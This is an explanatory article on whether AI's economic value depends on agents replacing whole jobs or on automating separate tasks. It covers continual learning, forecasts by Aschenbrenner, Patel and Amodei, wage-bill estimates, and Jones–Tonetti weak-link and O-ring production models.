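# The drop-in remote worker and the continual-learning bottleneck: does AI's economic value depend on replacing whole jobs?

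## What the dispute is about

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent (a program that carries out work as well as answering questions) that can take over a remote employee's whole job with about as much setup as a new hire needs. A firm would give it accounts, a manager and some documents to read, then leave it to do the job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in a 2024 forecast, and people have argued since over how much of AI's economic value depends on such agents. The whole-job view holds that most of the value of AI labour comes only when agents replace entire jobs. The task view is that automating separate tasks captures most of the value, while people continue to coordinate the tasks that make up each job. Much of the argument depends on the fact that the language models inside these agents, in ordinary use, do not learn from their work as an employee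 does.

### One job and its tasks

In one day, the in-house video editor of an interview show might trim a three-hour recording, tidy the machine-generated transcript and pick a few clips for social media. Each of these is a task, meaning a bounded piece of work with its own inputs and a result that someone can judge separately. For example, you can check the transcript by comparing it with the recording.

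A job is a lasting bundle of tasks, relationships and responsibilities that one worker holds, and parts of it are much harder to check in an afternoon. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel often uses his video editors as an example. He says they learn over many months, mostly by noticing small things, what the audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs he will accept. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he gave language models five out of ten for tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. By February 2026 his score for choosing clips had risen to about seven, but he was still hiring people for this kind of work because he had found no way to coach a model over time as he coaches an editor.

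Patel gave that second mark on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in conversation with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei expected a future AI to do the editor's job by controlling a computer. It would watch the earlier interviews, read online comments about them, review past edits, question Patel and his staff, and use what it learned to do the edit. He guessed there was a roughly even chance that within one to three years AI would match an editor with six months on the job. Patel's own forecast, made in 2025, gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job in any white-collar work by 2032.

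Those dates differ partly because Patel and Amodei disagree about what the six months are for. Patel thinks of them as practice, while Amodei thinks they are largely for gathering information, which a fast reader with access to the files could do much sooner.

### Why a new session starts without the last one

A language model is a very large network of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the usual account of how they are set. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further, using human ratings or problems with checkable answers, to improve its behavior and problem-solving. The weights stay fixed after release, so telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change them.

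Companies have reasons not to let models keep learning after release. Training a network on new material can wipe out abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that adjusted itself after every conversation.

Any information that isn't stored in a model's weights has to be given to it as text. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and it has to fit the instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. Anthropic's current flagship models take up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's beginner lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. In *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns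 that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills up.

Models improve within a session, which is one continuous run of a model. This is called in-context learning, and it comes from text in the context window, with the weights unchanged. OpenAI first demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020. Patel gives the example of writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. He throws one out, writes the paragraph himself and shows the model the replacement, and the next suggestion is often good. When the session ends, anything not saved elsewhere is lost, including what the model learned about his style.

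A model on its own answers a single prompt and stops. To work as an agent, it also needs a harness, the software around it that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model an assignment and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context window and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the work is finished or the harness stops it.

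The harness can also keep a complete log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes storing every event of a session outside the context window, where the agent can look it up later. The record may well survive, so it is a little too strong to say that the experience vanishes. But the next session begins with the same weights, and with only as much of the record in view as the harness or the model fetches. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session starts "with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats their comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with each new arrival remembering nothing of the previous shift.

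Developers compensate for this gap with text. When the context window is nearly full, the harness can ask the model for a summary and continue from the summary, at the risk of losing details. To carry information between sessions, the agent writes notes. If you state a preference on Tuesday, the model records it, and on Thursday the harness inserts the note into the context window before your first message. Notes, files or databases that an agent writes and reads back in later sessions are called external memory.

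Agents still do a great deal of work. As of December 2026, they write software, search the web, operate ordinary computer programs and can work on one assignment for hours. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code, a figure Linford (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*.

### Three claims

The pessimistic conclusion about present AI is that the models cannot deliver most of the value of AI labour, however skilled they are at tasks. This conclusion rests on three claims.

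1. The value claim: most of the value comes with agents that take over whole jobs.
2. The learning claim: an agent cannot hold a whole job unless it learns on the job.
3. The deficit claim: present systems cannot learn in that way.

The conclusion follows from the three claims together but not from any two of them, though it could still be true for some other reason. People tend to treat the claims as one because Patel, the conclusion's best-known advocate, argues for all three in the same essays. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he reasons that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that firms would gladly spend trillions on models that could do the same work. Firms don't spend that much, he says, because a job requires judgment and company-specific skill every day, which no set of abilities fixed in advance can cover.

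Holders of the task view can grant him nearly all of that and still reject the claim about economic value. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, maps the positions, and in it the case for tasks looks reasonable. A firm does not need an artificial employee to gain from AI. Sales software can find prospects and send bulk emails, which leaves the sales representative free to spend the day on tailored pitches and serious customers. If the work gets cheaper or better and demand grows, the human part of the job may become more valuable than before. The person keeps the knowledge that comes only with time, so the model's failure to accumulate it does the firm little harm. The economist David Autor hopes that AI, used well, could help to restore middle-skill work in this way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology"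 whose effects will take decades, much as factories needed more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Daron Acemoglu, also an economist, doubts that the recent advances will bring extraordinary productivity gains soon. The three positions imply gains of very different sizes, but none of them requires a drop-in worker.

The task view also runs into difficulty when tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who makes investment decisions and builds the financial models behind them. The modelling looks like a separate task that an AI could do, but the manager may want to work through the model to understand its assumptions, or may rely on an analyst who can explain the first draft and answer questions about it. Tawil reasonably takes this as a reason to expect people to stay in the workflow. But if tasks are hard to separate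 from a job, automating them one at a time will also yield less than a list of tasks suggests.

Amodei disputes the learning claim. He thinks that broad training plus in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that even without further invention they will bring in trillions of dollars of revenue. He points out that a million words of context would take a person days or weeks to read. As evidence he cites coding, where the lack of a year's experience at the company does not rank high among the complaints he sees about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that in that case, reading was all the learning the job required. Both seem to be right about coding, which suggests that the learning claim is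 true of some jobs and false of others, depending on how much of what the worker knows is written down.

They may also disagree less about money than they seem to. Patel put the world's wage bill at upwards of $50 trillion a year. AI revenue of $3 trillion, though enormous for a business, would equal only about 6% of that. Revenue is an imperfect measure of value because customers keep part of the value, but someone could consistently accept both Amodei's trillions in revenue and the value claim.

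Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even if AI progress stalled, developers could collect data on white-collar tasks and automate them within about five years. Models would be trained on the tasks in advance instead of learning them on the job. Patel thought that in such a stall less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, despite the tasks that models could technically perform.

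Others accept the deficit claim but aren't worried by it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in *Transformer*, expects that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds that models at roughly their present level would transform the economy even if they never learned continually. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed are furthest from both positions. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They reason, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must constantly revise its picture of it.

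Whether the deficit claim is true depends on what counts as learning. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic tells customers that their agents can now "learn from every session". The product stores memories as files, which Patel wouldn't call learning a skill. If learning means a change in the weights that fits one particular workplace, the deficit claim was still true of the products Patel knew of in mid-2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes a code-completion model, Cursor Tab, that does update from use. But it learns the same thing for everybody, from over 400 million requests a day, which is far more data than a single employer produces.

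By a looser standard, an agent has learned something if it does better this month because of what happened last month. Reading back a useful note would then count as learning, and the deficit would be a matter of degree. Researchers usually reserve the term continual learning for lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. An employer may not care which definition is used, as long as the video editor's replacement stops making the cut that the host complained about in March and applies the complaint to very different footage.

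## The argument that value arrives with whole jobs

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his book-length forecast *Situational Awareness*, that GPT-4 already had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's jobs, but that a handful of fixable limitations held it back. He called removing them "unhobbling" and expected it to turn the chatbot into something like a coworker by 2027. He also expected AI's economic value to jump when the coworker arrived, because firms would not yet have got much out of the earlier, weaker models.

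### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or message history or talked to anyone on the team. Such a person isn't much use yet, but is quite useful a month later. He called this the onboarding problem and thought very long context windows might solve it, since a model could take in a month's reading at once. He had some evidence that models can learn from text this way. Kalamang is a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. With a dictionary and a grammar in its context window, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who learned from the same materials.

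He also noted in a footnote that models, unlike people, could not turn what they learned in context into lasting skill. Patel later based much of his argument on this limitation.

Onboarding is the obstacle developers have made the least progress on. With the context windows and saved notes of December 2026, an agent can certainly read the documents, but a new hire also learns a lot that nobody has written down. A software engineer's blog, ezyang (2026), points out that a model may have to talk to people to get this information. Even an agent that could learn continually would often have to wait as long as a person does, because some lessons come only from releasing a feature. In Every's *Transcript* of a conversation about giving an agent to each of the company's employees, one speaker says getting an agent is easy but turning it into an excellent worker is "pretty hard".

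GPT-4 also couldn't think for long. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week. GPT-4 could reason coherently for about a few hundred tokens, which at that rate is a few minutes of human thought. A few hundred thousand tokens would be a working week, and millions would be months. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan, notice its mistakes and try again.

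That guess was a good one. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and agents now work on a single assignment for hours. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks a related forecast, that models would master a benchmark of very hard science questions within a generation or two. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3% on it with extended reasoning. Exam questions are short, however, and the AI coworker Aschenbrenner described was supposed to work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project.

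He considered using a computer the most straightforward of the three. The agent would join video calls, send email and work in the same programs as everyone else. Agents do now operate ordinary software, though producing a demonstration is easier than producing work someone would use. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI released in 2025, to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It transferred part of the article to one site and botched the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that an AI would complete the whole task by the end of 2026, and then only slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Agents have improved since that trial, but whether the researcher would want to use the finished product was the right standard for a coworker.

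Aschenbrenner got the 2027 date, which is still a year away, by extending trends. He expected computing power and better algorithms to contribute about as much progress between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, with further gains from unhobbling. The result would be AI that could do basically all cognitive work, by which he meant every job that people could do remotely. He admitted that the error bars were large, that training data might run out, and that unhobbling might produce only expert chatbots.

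### Why the value might jump

Aschenbrenner's economic argument starts from the "schlep", or tedious work, of fitting a weak model into a company. To get a 25% productivity gain from a chatbot, a firm may have to rebuild a workflow and retrain the people in it. A drop-in remote worker would require much less of this work, since the firm already knows how to take on a new colleague. If such workers arrive before firms have finished rebuilding, firms will have gained only a small part of the value the weaker models could have produced, and the value of AI will then rise steeply. He called this a "sonic boom" effect and thought the rise could be "somewhat discontinuous".

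Suppose an insurer needs three years to reorganise claims handling around a chatbot. If drop-in workers go on sale after two years, the insurer will have gained little by then and will gain a lot soon afterwards. If they go on sale after six, it will already have benefited from the chatbot for three years, so the increase will be smaller.

So far integration has been about as slow as he expected. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes large businesses struggling to fit AI into complex organisations. The payments company Ramp's index of business spending on AI tools shows that the share of businesses paying for them rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told the magazine he did not think the AI companies had built anything outside coding that meaningfully raises productivity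 for most white-collar workers.

The weaker half of the argument is the claim that a drop-in worker will be easy to integrate. In one sense this is true by definition, because an agent that needed a year of preparation wouldn't count as one. But a boom depends on such agents appearing suddenly. If each generation of agents instead needs somewhat less preparation than the last, firms will collect the gains gradually. Coding agents look more like the gradual case, since they became useful to programmers well before anyone could hand them a programmer's whole job.

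Even if the jump happens, most of the value of AI labour need not depend on whole-job agents. Slow integration delays the gains from automating tasks but doesn't make them smaller in the end. In his chapter on investment, Aschenbrenner (2024) himself extrapolated that a big technology company might reach AI revenue of $100 billion a year around mid-2026. To show that this was plausible, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month. That comes to $140 billion a year from a product that replaces nobody and saves the average worker a few hours a month. He expected far more from the drop-in worker and, like Patel, based this on the size of the world's white-collar wage bill.

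### Broad automation without a jump

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also think AI's economic value will come mainly from automating labour, but they expect AI to take over the work bit by bit. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue against the view that AI will benefit the economy mainly by speeding up research and development. They attribute that view to Amodei, to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, in a milder form, to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

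Erdil and Barnett start from the sources of past growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D perhaps as much again, so research accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Capital investment accounts for about half. The country also spends around twenty times as much on labour in general as on researchers' labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating the work the economy spends the most on would create the most value.

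They add that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They went through 14 of a medical scientist's tasks and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They reason that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs.

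One objection is that research contributed modestly in the past because researchers were scarce, whereas AI could make them plentiful and even improve itself. Erdil and Barnett think a runaway improvement in AI software would be about as likely as not if it depended on researchers' effort alone. They doubt that it does, because AI research also needs experiments, which require hardware, but they concede that the evidence on this is poor. Their evidence about research in general is stronger. Even if research accounts for all productivity growth that labour and capital don't explain, the estimates they cite give R&D spending only about half of labour's effect on output.

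Erdil and Barnett expect "broad automation" to come through a steady expansion of the tasks AI can do, over several years or even decades, rather than through the replacement of whole jobs from the start. They expect people to remain better at some complementary tasks for a long time. That is compatible with the task view for most of the period. They also expected large numbers of ordinary jobs to disappear before AI took over research. If Kharazian is right, however, the early gains have come in programming, which is closer to AI research than to most office work.

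In April 2025 the two founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said the company aimed to fully automate the economy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where agents practise by trial and reward. The agents use a computer, coordinate with others, cope with interruptions and carry out long assignments that have no clear test of success. The company is betting that developers can teach an agent most of a job before it is hired. Patel doubts this but has invested in the company.

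The founders described their market by adding up everyone's pay, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals include roofers and nurses, whose work an agent cannot do through a computer. A better estimate of what a drop-in remote worker could earn must first exclude such jobs.

### The wage bill as a calculation

The estimate multiplies four numbers: total labour compensation, the share of pay that goes to jobs people can do remotely, the share of that work AI replaces, and the price of the AI as a fraction of the wage. The product is the annual revenue of whoever sells the AI.

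Mechanize's $18 trillion is higher than both total US compensation, roughly $16.4 trillion a year, and wages and salaries without benefits, which were about $13 trillion in 2025 according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic income* (2026). The compensation figure is an estimate based on two news reports. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Corporate earnings were $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), so GDP was about $33 trillion a year. Gross domestic income measures the same economy from the income side, so the 49.6% share can be applied to that total.

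The usual source for the remote share is *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020). They used surveys of nearly 1,000 occupations and ruled out any in which, for instance, most respondents worked outdoors every day or operating vehicles was very important. That left 37% of US jobs, which accounted for 46% of wages because they tend to pay better. If benefits are distributed like wages, 46% of the $16.4 trillion is about $7.5 trillion.

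Dingel and Neiman describe their figure as an upper bound on the share of jobs that can be done from home. They wanted to know who could keep working in a pandemic, and they counted 98% of teachers as able to do so. The share is also lower in poorer countries. It is under 25% in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom, so it would be a mistake to apply the American share to Mechanize's $60 trillion in global wages.

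Nobody knows the other two numbers, but suppose that AI replaces a quarter of this work and costs a fifth of the wage. It would then replace work that pays about $1.9 trillion a year, and its sellers would take in about $380 billion a year. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the answer, so the number with the widest plausible range adds the most uncertainty. The table changes one assumption at a time from these starting values.

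| Assumption | Low value | Annual AI revenue | High value | Annual AI revenue | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total US pay | $13 trillion | $300 billion | $18 trillion | $410 billion | 1.4 |
| Share of pay in remote jobs | 13% | $110 billion | 46% | $380 billion | 3.5 |
| Share of that work replaced | 5% | $75 billion | 75% | $1,130 billion | 15 |
| AI price as a share of the wage | 1% | $19 billion | 50% | $940 billion | 50 |

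Price matters most for revenue, but it doesn't affect how much pay AI replaces. That depends mostly on the share replaced, which is probably near the low end at present. Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026) quotes a Google report that found people tried to automate a task from end to end in fewer than 10% of AI conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Conversations are a poor measure of pay, but most of these users clearly wanted help with a task rather than to hand it over.

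The 13% in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, for which Barnett had GPT-4o classify every task in the same occupational database. About 34% of tasks could be done remotely, but all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely in only 13% of occupations. These are shares of tasks and occupations, so they are only a rough guide to shares of pay. The difference is a problem for the whole-job view, because a drop-in remote worker can take over only jobs that are more or less entirely remote, while software for separate tasks can also do the remote parts of a nurse's or a builder's job. If tasks are spread fairly evenly across occupations, more than half of the remote work is in jobs that are only partly remote.

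### From wages replaced to revenue

In the starting case, employers stop paying $1.9 trillion in wages and pay $380 billion for AI, saving about $1.5 trillion. They need to keep some of that saving to have a reason to switch. If they compete, they will pass much of it on to customers as lower prices. The value to society could therefore be several times what the AI companies earn, and investors can infer much less about their returns from a wage bill than Mechanize implied in its announcement.

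Competition among AI suppliers would push the price down further. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If a job-holding agent cost a fifth of the wage and its price then fell at that pace, it would cost about 1.5% of the wage a year later. The $380 billion would shrink to about $29 billion unless customers bought more. The blogger abundanist, in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, expects cheap, good-enough models, many of them Chinese and open, to take the market that the leading laboratories are counting on. In the theoretical model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages converge to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker once computers can do all economically valuable work. Today's wages would then be a poor guide to what anyone could charge for the same work.

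Prices may stay high for longer than this suggests. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, and if only the newest model can hold a job, its maker can charge a premium until others catch up. Hardware may also be scarce. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a company like OpenAI has enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a range of 400,000 to around 300 million. While agents are scarce, firms will bid for them and use them first where wages are high. An agent with years of accumulated knowledge about a firm might also be hard to replace with a cheaper one.

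Cheap AI labour would also lead firms to buy much more of it than they ever bought from people, so today's wage bill isn't a ceiling. Barnett models this with a standard production function,

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, α is the weight on remote work and A stands for technology. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other. Barnett sets α at 34%, lets remote labour grow 100 to 1,000 times, and assumes that half of the displaced people move into other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold.

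The same formula shows that revenue and value can differ widely. Suppose remote work grows a hundredfold and each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. At the low elasticity, the economy nearly doubles, but remote work's share of income falls from 34% to less than 1%. Barnett compares this to farming, which became so productive that it is now only 1–2% of the US economy. At the high elasticity, remote work receives about 96% of a far larger total income.

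Barnett favours the high case, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 although roughly a third of workers had started working from home. This seems weak support, because those workers were mostly doing their old jobs, and the question is whether more remote work could make up for missing nurses or builders. He acknowledges that the small fall might mean only that many tasks were already remote. He also cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which mostly fall between 1 and 3, though he thinks the true figure may be about 4. Other economists expect far less from automation in general. Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, as reported by Wachter and Wachter. Jones and Tonetti find output only 4% higher by 2040, because the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating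 the rest.

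## How the value of tasks adds up to the value of a job

Economists' estimates of the gains from automation differ so much partly because they disagree about how tasks combine. If tasks are independent, the savings from automating them add up. If every task is essential, a single task that AI can't do may limit the gains from automating all the others.

To compare the two ideas, take an analyst at a consulting firm who writes one market report a week. The job has ten tasks, such as collecting data, building a forecast and drafting the text, and each takes four hours of a forty-hour week. AI gets good at these tasks one after another. The hardest task for AI is talking to the client about which questions the report should answer.

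### Adding up the savings

The simplest approach is the one that Acemoglu took in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets you estimate the gain to a whole economy by multiplying the share of activity that an improvement affects by the size of the saving there:

Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving.

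Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, a figure that comes from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, that paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he relied on, AI saved about 27% of the labour on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost, so the total cost saving on these tasks is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

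For the analyst, two of the ten tasks would be exposed to AI, and AI would be worth using on slightly less than half of one task. That is about 1 hour 50 minutes a week, and saving 27% of it frees half an hour. Because pay is only part of the report's cost, the report gets about 0.7% cheaper.

All three inputs predate agents. The experiments gave people a chat assistant to help them write or answer customers. The 23% figure comes from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), where a firm often has to pay for a model that does only one thing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), also on computer vision, finds that automating part of a task can be profitable when automating all of it would cost too much. For zoologists, every worthwhile use automated only part of a task, because the models were expensive to develop and a person still had to interpret the results.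 A general language model needs much less custom development, so 23% is probably too low for the analyst's work.

Updating these inputs changes the answer a lot. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, the gain would rise from 0.7% to 2.9%. If AI also did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, instead of saving 27% of it, the gain would be about 11%. If twice as many tasks were also exposed, it would be about 21%.

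*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a different calculation to reach a total gain of about 20%. It multiplies the same 19.9% exposed share by a productivity gain of 175.1%, based on experiments with newer models, and by labour's 57% share of costs. This looks too high. The calculation leaves out whether the tasks are worth automating, and it uses a productivity gain in place of the saving in Acemoglu's formula, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs about 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64% and the total gain drops to about 7%. If only 23% of the exposed tasks are worth automating, it drops to 1.7%.

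The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also questioned some of Acemoglu's choices. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reports that they estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. That seems more reasonable for present systems than Acemoglu's 0.7% over the decade, though it is still far from explosive growth.

Hulten's theorem adds up the savings from automating each task, which supports the view that AI can be valuable without replacing whole jobs. On this account, automating the tenth task saves as much as automating the first, so a firm that automates half of the tasks gets half of the saving. But the theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it becomes unreliable when AI takes over most of a job.

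### When one task limits the rest

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, assume that tasks are complements, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Their production function resembles Barnett's but has many tasks in place of two kinds of work:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the weight of that task and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If there are ten tasks and σ is below 1, output stays finite even when nine of them are done in infinite amounts, because the tenth limits it. Jones and Tonetti call a limiting task like this a weak link.

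For ten equal tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to ten divided by the sum of all the 1/Yᵢ. Before automation, each Yᵢ is 1, the sum is 10 and output is 1. If AI makes nine tasks free and unlimited, their terms shrink to zero. Only the analyst's term remains, so output is 10. Jones and Tonetti give a general version,

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of costs that went to the tasks AI makes free. In the example s is 0.9, which gives 10 again.

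This assumes that the analyst does no more of the tenth task than before. But the analyst now has 36 spare hours a week. If the analyst spends them all talking to clients, the amount of the tenth task also increases tenfold, and output reaches 100 times its original level. The table shows output as a multiple of that original level.

| Tasks AI makes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, with the saved time moved to the remaining tasks |
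|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |

In every column, most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. At an elasticity of 0.5, with no time reallocated between tasks, automating the first five tasks doubles output, and automating the ninth alone also doubles it.

Both sides can cite this result. Proponents of the task view can say that the firm increased its output tenfold while still employing the analyst, so it doesn't need a drop-in worker. Proponents of the whole-job view can answer that further progress on the nine automated tasks won't help. All the remaining gain depends on automating the tenth task, which would remove the limit altogether.

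But low elasticity also weakens the case for the whole-job view. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does, with infinite productivity, all the work that people could do remotely at a computer. They assume this work accounts for half of what workers earn, or about a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples. Replacing every remote worker would still leave jobs such as nursing and roofing, which would then become the weak links limiting output. The argument that one leftover task ruins the value of automating a job also implies that leftover jobs hold down the value of automating the others.

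The evidence for weak links is mostly historical. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on how many tasks machines took over each year. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research for those numbers, a step they describe as "heroic". The estimate also depends on the elasticity of 0.3, and falls to 57% at 0.1.

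Their forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the general pattern of American business, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones (2026) concludes from the same reasoning in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links are gone. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

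Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones extrapolates from a century in which about 2% of tasks a year moved from people to machines, whereas a general-purpose AI might take over tasks much faster. That is a fair objection to the dates, but the limit remains as long as any weak links do. *Comment on Barnett 2025* points out that Barnett's high elasticities, measured across today's economy, can't show whether a bottleneck exists, because workers and firms have never had a nearly unlimited supply of remote work. The analyst's job may also have a lower elasticity than the economy as a whole, because more spreadsheets are a poor substitute for finding out what the client wants.

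### Quality, and the value of the work that remains

Poor work on one task can also reduce the value of the others. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of every step together when calculating a product's value, so one bad step can ruin the whole product.

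Suppose an agent does all ten of the analyst's tasks, each with 95% accuracy. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole report is right about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). To get the whole report right 90% of the time, the agent would need about 99% accuracy on each task. Improving one task also helps more when the others are done well. Raising one task's accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a correct report if the other nine are at 95%, but half a point if they are at 80%.

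That is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the analyst, but it can be good for an analyst who stays. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Imas goes through their model step by step. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and each hour adds a units of quality to a task. Output is

(ah/n)^n.

If AI takes over k of the tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker can spread the same hours over fewer tasks, and output becomes

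θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k).

Four hours of the analyst's work on a task count as a quality of 1. When AI takes over one task, each of the other nine gets nearly four and a half hours, and its quality rises to 1.11. Multiplying those nine qualities together gives 2.58, so the report improves as long as AI does its task at least 39% as well as the analyst did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

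These numbers are surely too generous, because four extra hours on a forecast rarely make it twice as good. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the AI would have to reach 62% of the old standard. But the direction of the effect seems right for a lot of professional work. One example in Gans, *The Last Ten Per Cent*, is a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and has more time for the client's strategy.

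The focus mechanism also makes the last task hard to automate. By then the analyst spends forty hours a week on the client instead of four, and in the model the quality of that task has risen tenfold. An AI that only matched the old four-hour standard would reduce the value of the report by 90%. It would have to match the forty-hour standard or be cheap enough to make up for the loss. People who compare a new model with an ordinary worker may therefore underestimate what it takes to replace a worker who already has good tools.

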